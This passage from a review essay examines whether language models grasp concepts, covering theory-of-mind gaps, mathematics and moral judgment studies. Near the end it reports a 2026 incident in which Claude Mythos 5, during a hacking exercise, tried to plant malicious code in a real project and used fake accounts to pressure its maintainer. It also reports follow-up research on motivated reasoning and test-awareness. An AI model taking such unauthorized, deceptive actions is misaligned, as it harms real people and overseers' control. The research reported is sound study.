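*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar gap on some tests but not others. A model may correctly state what a character knows but fail to use this to predict or judge what the character does. On one test, a Llama model identified mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Across models, the gap on that test ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On a second test it was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. Changing the prompts closed part of the gap.

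*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may have the right representations but not use them to choose its actions. If better prompts close part of the gap, the ability can't be entirely missing. To test whether representations affect actions, the paper proposes altering a model's representation of another player's beliefs during a card game such as Hanabi and checking whether the model plays differently. It also notes that people can know the rules of chess and still struggle to think a few moves ahead.

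In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, a concept is a temporary label in working memory that links step-by-step reasoning to a person's many "informational models," such as mental images, maps, motor skills and prototypes (Machery, 2026, reviewing Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*). When someone reasons about cats, the label *cat* is part of a sentence-like thought and also gives her access to what she knows about how cats look and move. Two uses of the label count as the same concept if they point to the same lasting store of information.

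Shea regards deep neural networks as good models of these stores. So on his view, an image classifier may be more like the store a concept gives access to than like the concept itself. A chatbot that reasons in writing has something closer to a label, because it can still use the word "skunk" from the first line of its reasoning when it reaches the fifth. The important question is whether the word calls up what the network can represent about skunks. A model that defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it may have both the words and the knowledge but link them poorly.

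Machery's main objection is that Shea doesn't explain which information belongs to the label. Thinking about cats may lead someone to think about poetry, but her knowledge of poetry isn't part of her concept of cats. Shea also says that reasoning depends only on the form of thoughts, and Machery doubts this is possible if something outside the thoughts makes two labels the same. These are real gaps, but the theory has an advantage for comparisons with AI because under it, researchers would test the link between a label and its information, which neither a similarity score nor a good definition does.

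### Mathematics

A model failed the rhyming poem, an easy problem, but models have solved hard problems in mathematics, where the concepts are extremely sparse. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that Anthropic's Claude had taken 30 minutes to solve a problem that had stumped him. Another researcher in the same article says that models can now produce "real math, new math".

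Appearances can mislead in mathematics, as they do with Keil's raccoon. The number 91 looks as much like a prime as 97 does, but it is 7 × 13. Closeness to a prototype doesn't help with a category like the primes. To prove anything about them, a system has to apply the exact definition at every step where it matters, which a program that could only recite the definition couldn't do.

New results of this kind are good evidence that some models can reason with rule-defined concepts. Children find such concepts the hardest to acquire in Sloutsky's account, so the order of difficulty seems to be quite different for models. But a proof shows the best that a system can do, perhaps after many failed attempts, while the error rate on the Potemkin tests shows how it usually does. A model could prove a great theorem and still occasionally misuse a simple term, and anyone who relies on it for everyday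 work needs to know about both.

The success also doesn't necessarily carry over to other concepts. Mathematical definitions are explicit and complete, and a program can check each step. Most everyday concepts have no such definition, and people settle doubtful cases using knowledge that nobody has written down.

Some mathematicians also object to treating results as the point of their subject. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes a worry that publicity about AI's achievements misrepresents mathematics, whose main goal is to expand human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that what machines produce was always a by-product of mathematicians' work. Collas cites Fields Medalist William Thurston, who preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems.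 The concern is mainly with what people understand, not with whether models understand their own proofs, since a model could prove a theorem without helping any mathematician see why it is true.

This concern still has something in common with the Potemkin argument. Solving a hard problem used to be an excellent sign of understanding, because people could rarely do it without understanding the idea, and they could usually explain it afterward. In the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, a proof was a keystone for human mathematicians. A different kind of solver may produce a proof without being able to explain the idea, so we have to test for the explanation separately.

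Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that to grasp how something works is to be able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. To test a model's understanding of its proof by this standard, researchers could ask which step depends on a particular assumption, or what remains true without that assumption, and then check the answers. A look-up table of finished proofs would fail this test because it could not answer such questions.

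People who ask whether a model understands a concept may mean any of several abilities or properties, and each requires different evidence.

| What "understands" may mean | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups things as people do | Odd-one-out choices and similarity scores on varied items | A correct definition |
| Has an internal representation that works as a concept | Altering the representation and checking whether the answers change | A high similarity score |
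| Can recognize and produce examples | Error rates on new cases, next to those of people who define the concept equally well | A correct definition, or a few correct uses |
| Uses the concept without a prompt to do so | Applied questions that don't mention it | Correct answers to direct questions |
| Can derive new results from a definition | Proofs that a computer has checked | Human-like typicality ratings |
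| Knows why something is so | Correct answers about altered cases | A finished proof |
| Has the concept through its own contact with the world | The system's training data, senses and actions | Good performance |
| Has conscious experience of what it thinks about | None of the evidence above | Fluent descriptions of experience |

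## Moral concepts as a test case

Many moral concepts are as sparse as mathematical ones, but few are as well defined. A pickpocket, an embezzler and someone who takes a neighbor's car without permission are all thieves, though their acts look nothing alike. Taking the same car with the owner's permission is not theft, even though it may look identical.

Suppose acts of taking vary on six independent features: whether they happen by day or night, by hand or by computer, openly or secretly, whether the item is cheap or valuable, whether the owner is a stranger, and whether the owner consents. If only consent matters, one feature in six is relevant and *theft* has a density of 0.17. This is the same density as the category of short-tailed Ziblets, which young children couldn't learn from examples alone.

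As with cats, the figure depends on which features we list. Thieves often act in secret, and their victims are often upset. If we replace the time of day with the owner's distress, and if secrecy and distress always accompany a lack of consent, three of the six features are relevant and the density rises to about 0.5. But consent isn't visible, as a tail is, so a child has to work out who owns the thing and what the owner agreed to. The broader category *wrong* is harder still, because it also covers lies, cruelty and broken promises, which have no obvious feature in common.

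### How children learn about right and wrong

If *theft* is like *love* in Sloutsky's account, children should say the word before they have the concept, and need other people to point out what matters. The best-known studies of moral development were designed for other purposes and didn't calculate density, so they test these predictions only loosely.

In the 1930s, Jean Piaget asked children who was naughtier, a child who broke fifteen cups by accident or one who broke a single cup while sneaking jam. Younger children tended to choose the child who broke fifteen. This fits Sloutsky's account, because damage is easier to see than intentions. But later researchers found that even preschoolers consider intentions when a story makes them clear. This resembles the result with Ziblets and Flurps, where children's choices followed the category much more often once its rule was easy to notice.

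Judith Smetana's work in the early 1980s fits this account less well. Preschoolers tended to say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but they were more lenient about breaking conventions, such as rules about where to put away toys. Children that age seem too young to make a distinction that depends on a mature prefrontal cortex. But a child who gets hit usually cries, so *hitting* may be a fairly dense category that children can learn without much instruction. Fraud, whose victim may never find out, would be a better test of whether sparse moral categories come later.

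Some evidence also suggests that moral evaluation starts in infancy, but that evidence has weakened. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. A large replication across many laboratories later found no such preference.

As with *love*, a child's own feelings may make moral categories denser than they appear to an observer. Thill and Twomey cite findings that abstract words tend to carry more emotion than concrete ones, and that emotional experience is linked to how quickly people classify abstract words but not concrete ones. If other children have taken a child's toys, the anger the child felt may be a feature that thefts share. Rączaszek-Leonardi and Zubek (2023), in *Is love an abstract concept?*, go further and argue that infants' first categories concern how other people's actions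 relate to what the infant feels, as in a game of peekaboo. They present no data on moral learning, so their argument is a reason to doubt the list of six features but doesn't provide a better list.

### Whether shared concepts must come first

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can even try to give the systems human values. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), makes the argument mathematically. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and infers what she wants. If ζ is her path and *R* describes how much she values each outcome, then

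P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R).

The program normally assumes that she knows how her surroundings work. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption and have the program also infer her *construal* T̃, a simplified picture of what her actions lead to:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose a program records her doing this twice and then going to the bakery on a day when it is open to the street. Suppose also that, 95% of the time, people choose their favorite of the places they think they can reach. A program that assumes Alice knows the building is unlocked will assign a 95% probability to her preferring the restaurant. If it instead starts with even odds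 on whether she knows, it will assign a probability of about 90% to her preferring the bakery.

These numbers are invented, but Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They also derived an upper limit on how much worse a program can do by ignoring construals. The limit grows with the gap between the real world and the person's picture of it, and with γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

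The researchers then showed 100 people the paths of four simulated walkers, each through three mazes with shortcuts that a walker might not notice. Participants said which of two goals each walker preferred. At least 98% were right about three of the walkers, and 70% were right about the difficult one, who preferred a goal that was usually out of reach without the shortcuts. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that inferred construals and at 0.76 with those of the program that didn't.

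Each correlation is based on only four data points, far too few to show that one program matches people better. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not notice the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this idea, but not that they would think of it themselves.

A more basic objection is that Alice already has the relevant concept. She knows what an unlocked building is but has missed one. Most of the paper's other examples are of this kind, such as a driver who doesn't see a car in the blind spot. Someone who lacks the concept of consent has a different problem, which the experiment doesn't cover.

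"Prerequisite" is also too strong, because the successful program infers concepts and values together. For some moral concepts, the two may be inseparable. Philosophers call words like *cruel* "thick" because they describe an act and condemn it at the same time, and someone who learned to pick out cruel acts without learning that people object to them would have missed part of the meaning. Rane and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. They wrote the possible construals into the program by hand, whereas real situations have countless features.

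A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. A program that sorted acts of taking property by secrecy instead of consent would conclude that people object to secrecy, and it might then approve of a robbery in broad daylight. But sharing the concept of consent is not enough to share the value people place on it, since a con artist also needs to understand consent very well.

### Moral judgments of people and models

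Language models learn about morality from text and from people's ratings, and their judgments on standard cases closely match people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Delphi, an early specialized model, learned from 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from people in the United States. The survey also reports that larger models' preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare resemble people's average preferences but are more extreme.

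In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the match holds when a small change in wording alters the meaning. They took 30 acts from earlier studies and reworded each one, in one case by a single letter. 374 people rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The table shows some of the average ratings for the original and reworded acts.

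| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Working to free wrongfully (then: rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (then: shave) him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Trying to find the owner (then: the key) of an expensive briefcase | 3.36, then −0.47 | 3.64, then 3.74 |
| Setting traps for stray cats (then: rats) | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

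The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original acts, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so noise in the human averages can't explain the drop.

The high scores on the original acts show little beyond the models' ability to tell good acts from bad ones. People rated every act as clearly good or clearly bad. If a program gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another, its ratings would correlate with the published averages at 0.99.

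Some of the reworded acts are very strange, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might process "shave" as a misprint, but "rightfully convicted" is an ordinary phrase. The more serious limitation is that all four models are old, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The other three were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments.

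A model can also fail by responding to details that don't matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of ordinary people to explain which features of a case were morally relevant and why. On 12 published cases, judges rated every model at least as highly as the people, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. On new cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features.

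Newer models seem to handle such details better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 cases with and without distractions, such as an unrelated story or chat history. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. However, a model that listed the same wrong features each time would also pass, because this method measures stability. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the cases without distractions.

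The two kinds of test complement each other because applying *theft* correctly requires a model to ignore the five irrelevant features and respond to the sixth. A model could do very well on a test of stability while overlooking the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully." Another could do well on Schröder and colleagues' test only because it reacted to every change of wording. A good study would make both kinds of change to the same cases.

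A model may reach the same moral verdict as people for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of people, 867 in all. The case was a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most models, like people, rated the doctor more favorably for reporting. But people didn't rate the doctor who reported as any keener to help others, and they suspected more hostility toward colleagues (a rise of 0.66 on a six-point scale). All five models rated the doctor who reported as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility didn't consistently rise.

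The correlations in this study also hide some failures. The smallest Llama 3.1 model's character ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, but it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost the same (4.09 and 4.08).

### Judging an act and acting on the judgment

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence of a systematic gap between the moral principles models state and the judgments they make about cases. An incident in July 2026 showed another gap, between what a model says about an act and whether it does it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that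 no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked about the attack, that it would harm a real person and was not part of the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run when allowed to continue. When the researchers also added a section telling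 it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 may have applied the concept of harm correctly and not cared, or it may not have applied the concept at all while it was working. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question draws attention to the harm, much as an experimenter points out a short tail, but nothing in the task did so.

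The model may also have applied the concept wrongly. It often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to complete tasks causes it, but they describe their evidence as indirect. They also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behavior.

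In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1% or less for Anthropic's newer models. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so their real improvement may be smaller than the difference in these figures. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model usually reasoned that the results it received were fake.

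### Whether a moral judgment must motivate

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to make apt moral judgments from a stronger kind of moral competence that also requires motivation and concern for others. It denies that current models have the stronger kind. Philosophers disagree about whether the first is possible without the second.

*Internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends a version that makes an exception for people who are being irrational. He points out that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. If judgment and motivation were separate, we would have to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks that good people care directly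 about things like honesty and other people's welfare, and that someone moved only by the general desire would have a kind of moral fetish.

*Externalists* such as David Brink reply that we can easily imagine an amoralist, someone who knows that stealing is wrong but feels no motivation to avoid it. Depression can also leave someone's moral opinions intact while removing any wish to act on them. Adina Roskies adds the case of patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who can give normal answers to moral questions but behave badly. Internalists can answer that the amoralist only means that *other people* call stealing wrong, and that the patients may still use moral words but have lost the ability to make real moral judgments. This reply is hard to refute, partly because it risks counting a judgment as sincere only when motivation follows.

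The Mythos 5 example can't settle the dispute. The model's output included the claims that an attack would cause harm and was not part of the task. Someone could accept both of these claims about facts and rules without judging that the attack was wrong. Even if the output had called the attack wrong, an externalist could say that the model made a moral judgment and ignored it. An internalist could say either that the judgment was insincere or that a stronger motivation to finish the task outweighed it.

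On either view, a model's answers to moral questions are poor evidence of what it will do. Researchers could test its actions by giving it two versions of the same task, changing only whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack. If the model attacks equally often in both versions, consent has no influence on what it does, even if it can explain well why consent matters.
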